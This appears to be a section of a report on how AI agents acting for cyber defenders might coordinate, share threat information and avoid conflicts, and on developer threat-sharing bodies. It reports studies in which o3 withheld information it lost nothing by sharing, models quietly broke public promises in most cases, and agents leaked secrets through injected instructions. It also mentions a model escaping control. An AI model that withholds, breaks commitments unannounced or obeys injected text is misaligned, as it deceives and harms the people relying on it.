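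The researchers also ran ordinary software that followed fixed rules. The table gives results for tasks in which moving any appointment carried the same penalty.

| Method | Meetings booked |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, everyone tells the organiser the cost of every slot | 100% |
| AI agents, depending on the model | 77–93% |
| Fixed rules, each person only accepts or refuses proposed slots | 62% |
| Fixed rules with the strongest privacy protection | 46% |

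The agents did much better than the rules that disclosed the least, but a simple procedure with full disclosure beat all the agents. Defenders might therefore do better to agree on a procedure for routine checks than to let their agents negotiate each one. But they would have to accept full disclosure, and a police force may not want to tell a company how much it values every server.

Sharing too little can also hurt others. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6 per cent of audited messages, compared with 29 per cent for the other models. When some appointments were much costlier to move than others, it caused more unnecessary disruption than any other model. If an agent in a hunt reveals only that its owner is "interested" in a server, the others can't judge how much work a takedown would ruin.

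The test assumed that every agent reported its calendar truthfully. Real defenders could exaggerate the importance of their operations to make others give way.

### Will agents share what they find?

AI can greatly reduce the work of sharing information. An agent could remove names from a bank's report, put it in the right format and send it within seconds. Another could read thousands of reports and pick out the few that matter to a small town. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that the pilot will examine whether AI helps state and local governments make better decisions and respond faster, so it may produce evidence on the second use.

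Agents may not share information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. They instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. To complete a task, an agent needed four particular pieces, most of which others held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. With perfect cooperation, the agents would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

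To find out why groups fell short, the researchers replaced half of the exchange with software. In one version the software made all the requests, and in another it answered them. The table shows the share of the 204 tasks that four of the eight models completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
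| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Of the two OpenAI models in the table, o3 was more capable than o3-mini but completed a third as many tasks. It did very well when software answered the requests, so it was able to do the tasks. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information for no benefit, and the agents' written reasoning included explicit decisions to withhold it.

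The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is less clear. It answered 95 per cent of requests when agents did everything, and did badly only when software made the requests. Perhaps there were too many automatic requests for it to handle.

A 10 per cent bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of those that struggled with the work. Both remedies are easy to apply. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may not need either remedy, but a group of defenders would be wise to test for the problem before relying on its agents to cooperate.

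Other experiments use games that reward selfishness. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, agents shared resources such as a fishery, and most models of the time used them up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences between developers explained more of the variation than differences in model size, generation or ability to reason.

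How much an agent shares may depend on who trained its model, so a defender that switches supplier could start free-riding without meaning to. Owners can also tell their agents to withhold information. The phishing takedown companies kept their feeds to themselves to protect their business, and faster software wouldn't have made them share.

### Will agents look in the same places?

Maintainers of open-source software already receive duplicate reports from people who use the same AI tools. Experiments suggest that agents are unusually bad at avoiding each other's choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to name something from a category, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some had an incentive to match an unseen partner's answer, and others to give a different one. Each model's partner was another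 copy of the same model.

| Incentive | Copies of a model agreed | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Give a different answer | 27% | 4% |

If ten defenders each chose one place to search, these rates would produce about 12 matching pairs out of 45 for defenders using copies of one model, and about two for people. Naming cities isn't much like searching for an adversary, but the task tests whether agents can avoid the obvious answer, which matters because a clever adversary won't hide in the obvious place.

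The models often wrote out a good strategy, such as choosing something obscure, but still gave the same answer as their copies far more often than people matched each other. Pairing different models reduced the overlap, as did telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random. Telling models that they faced a copy of themselves made little difference.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from two-player games. Copies of a model did well when they were rewarded for making the same choice, but several models did badly when the players had to make different choices. The success at making the same choice didn't carry over to larger teams.

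A stronger model can become a disadvantage once enough agents use it. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with the minority game, where 11 players choose side A or B at the same time. Players on the less crowded side gain a point, and the rest lose one. Choosing where to search is similar, since a place is usually more worth checking when few others are searching it.

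Some players ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Suppose each weaker player favours one side with a probability of ½ + ε, and each stronger player picks the other side with probability *q*. If the stronger players all follow this rule, they cancel out the weaker players' lean when their share of the group reaches

*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1).

Above that share, they crowd onto the side they expected to be empty. The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737, which gives a share of 0.14, or between one and two of the 11 players. The results were close to this prediction.

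| Players running the stronger model | Their average advantage per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

This was a small pilot with one to three runs per setting, and the advantage of a single strong player could easily be due to chance. The loss with six strong players is clearer but less surprising, because six of 11 players put themselves in the majority if they all make the same choice by following a shared rule. The researchers also gave every player a private random number to help keep them from crowding onto the same choice. The weaker players mentioned the number in 88 per cent of their explanations, but few choices followed it.

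None of these agents could ask the others what they had chosen. A clearinghouse that assigned each agent a different area would prevent most of the overlap without relying on the agents to be unpredictable. It wouldn't stop agents from adopting one another's mistakes. *Position* (2026) argues that larger models defer to each other more than small ones do, reaching near-total consensus and correcting few errors. If one agent wrongly identified a hospital's server as the adversary's, the others might agree instead of checking.

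### Acting before anyone can check

When a police registry shows a conflict, the two officers have time to phone each other before a raid, but an AI agent could request a malicious domain's removal within seconds of finding it. If defenders' agents planned 10,000 actions a day, and conflicts were as frequent as in RISSafe, at one for every three actions, people would have to resolve over 3,000 conflicts a day.

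Programmers who run several agents at once have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a warning about a conflicting change often comes too late because agents work so quickly. It proposes dividing up the work beforehand and deciding the order in which to combine the results. This approach suits a planned takedown better than a chase, in which defenders don't know in advance which servers the adversary will use next.

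Agents could instead announce each action just before taking it and agree to wait if another agent objects. This works only if they keep the agreement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, including public goods, a shared fishery and the volunteer's dilemma. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised to do, then let it choose privately. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning.

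The figure overstates the likely problem in a hunt, because the researchers assigned the promises, each game lasted one round, and nobody punished a broken promise. Some broken promises also made the whole group better off. The broken commitments in *CooperBench* are more worrying in one respect, because those agents gained nothing by breaking them.

Defenders can have software enforce the check instead of relying on promises. *Claim Plane* (2026) tests this approach with programming agents, which must declare an intended change and get permission before making it. Similarly, a registry could hold the credentials an agent needs to seize a domain and release them only if no other defender has claimed it. Each claim would need to expire, or one careless agent could block everyone else indefinitely. The rule would also bind only defenders who had agreed to hand over their credentials, and a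 company with its own court order might refuse.

### New ways to leak

AI can increase the number of organisations that receive a sharing group's reports, because those that could never read the reports themselves can now have an agent read them all. Each new recipient adds a chance of a leak. An agent may also reveal a secret to someone who asks in the right way, or who hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads.

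*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces a test for part of this problem. An agent represents one party while talking to another, who may press it for confidential information over several messages. The test also penalises an agent that refuses reasonable requests from its own side. Without this penalty, an agent could get a perfect score for secrecy by telling nobody anything.

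The agents in *CalBench* never revealed the private reasons for their appointments, but their messages let others work out when people were busy. An adversary would make the same kind of inference. An agent that keeps asking about one network address reveals an interest in it, even if it never explains why.

When defenders use the same model, their leaks are not independent. If 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of falling for a trick, and it works on either all of them or none, the secret stays safe 99 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if the leaks were independent. The shared model protects the secret better in this example, but an adversary who can use the same model can practise on a private copy until a trick works, and then use it on any of the 100. Different models would force the adversary to practise more, although it would still need to trick only one agent.

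The most reliable protection is to give an agent only the secrets it needs. An agent that checks domains through private set intersection can't reveal another defender's full list because it never receives that list.

### How AI developers share threat information

A hunt for a dangerous AI system would depend heavily on the companies that build such systems. Their main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026).

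All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in AI models, such as prompts that bypass their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Examples of such capabilities in the Forum's *Progress Update* are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks and acting autonomously. The update also reports that members have shared all three kinds of information and have improved their models' security as a result, but this is the members' own assessment.

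Unlike the Cyber Threat Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum has not announced a minimum contribution. Its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes the sharing as voluntary. The full agreement isn't public, and *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, says it is unclear how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it. The comment says a private channel might still encourage companies to share safety research they wouldn't publish.

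Members have an obvious reason to cooperate against people who copy their models. A blog post called *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect distillation attacks in April 2026. The same copier can threaten all three, much as a new virus threatens every antivirus company's customers. It would be harder to get a company to share a discovery that embarrasses it, such as evidence that its own model has escaped.

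Developers also publish reports on how criminals and governments misuse their models. The think tank CNAS (2026) discusses an attack in which people left most of the work to Anthropic's AI and supervised only the strategy. Anthropic discovered it through its own monitoring, which CNAS considers a reason for AI companies and the government to share more information. But when Anthropic published its account in November 2025, some security researchers complained that it contained no indicators they could look for in their own networks. This is a fair criticism of the report as a warning to defenders, but if Anthropic had published the indicators, the attackers would also have learned which ones to abandon, so a private group is a better place to share them.

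The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a wider group, the AI-ISAC, to share information about AI-related threats under the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 a senior CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). On 12 November a federal task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

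IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that existing centres could share this information. As the information technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC has an interest in saying so, but attackers who use AI still attack banks and hospitals, which already have ISACs. An AI-ISAC would add most if it brought in AI developers outside the Forum's six members.

Others have proposed new organisations for sharing threat information. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion centre, and *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a group involving the chipmaker Nvidia plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange. New organisations may not help if companies fear the legal consequences of using them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has asked for clearer protections for sharing. The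 Department of Homeland Security's new council for discussing threats to infrastructure lacks the liability protections of the one it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

### Better or worse than people?

Many failures of human defenders come from a lack of time and attention, which AI agents could avoid because software can check every action at any hour. Volunteers in the Conficker Working Group burned out and missed domains, and FBI agents had no time to enter targets in a registry. AI agents can also improve quickly, since changing how pairs were organised in the *Relic* test doubled their success without a better model. When communication fails, AI agents may even agree more easily than people, because copies of a model are good at choosing the same answer.

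One argument against relying on agents is that human defenders often failed even when they had the information they needed or could have looked it up. Microsoft could have checked a registry before the Citadel takedown. The CIA and the military understood each other's plans for the extremist forum and still disagreed. Agents acting for these organisations would presumably have had the same instructions and reached the same deadlock sooner. The remedies that worked in the experiments also came from someone who could set the rules for every agent, and nobody can do that for independent defenders.

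The evidence is strongest for giving agents routine checks under fixed rules, and weak for letting them settle disputes between owners. An experiment closer to a hunt would give ten agents from different developers conflicting private instructions, some to watch a hidden server and others to seize it. An eleventh agent would play the adversary, observing their actions and questioning any that would talk to it. Researchers could then compare how often the adversary escaped from groups with and without a registry.
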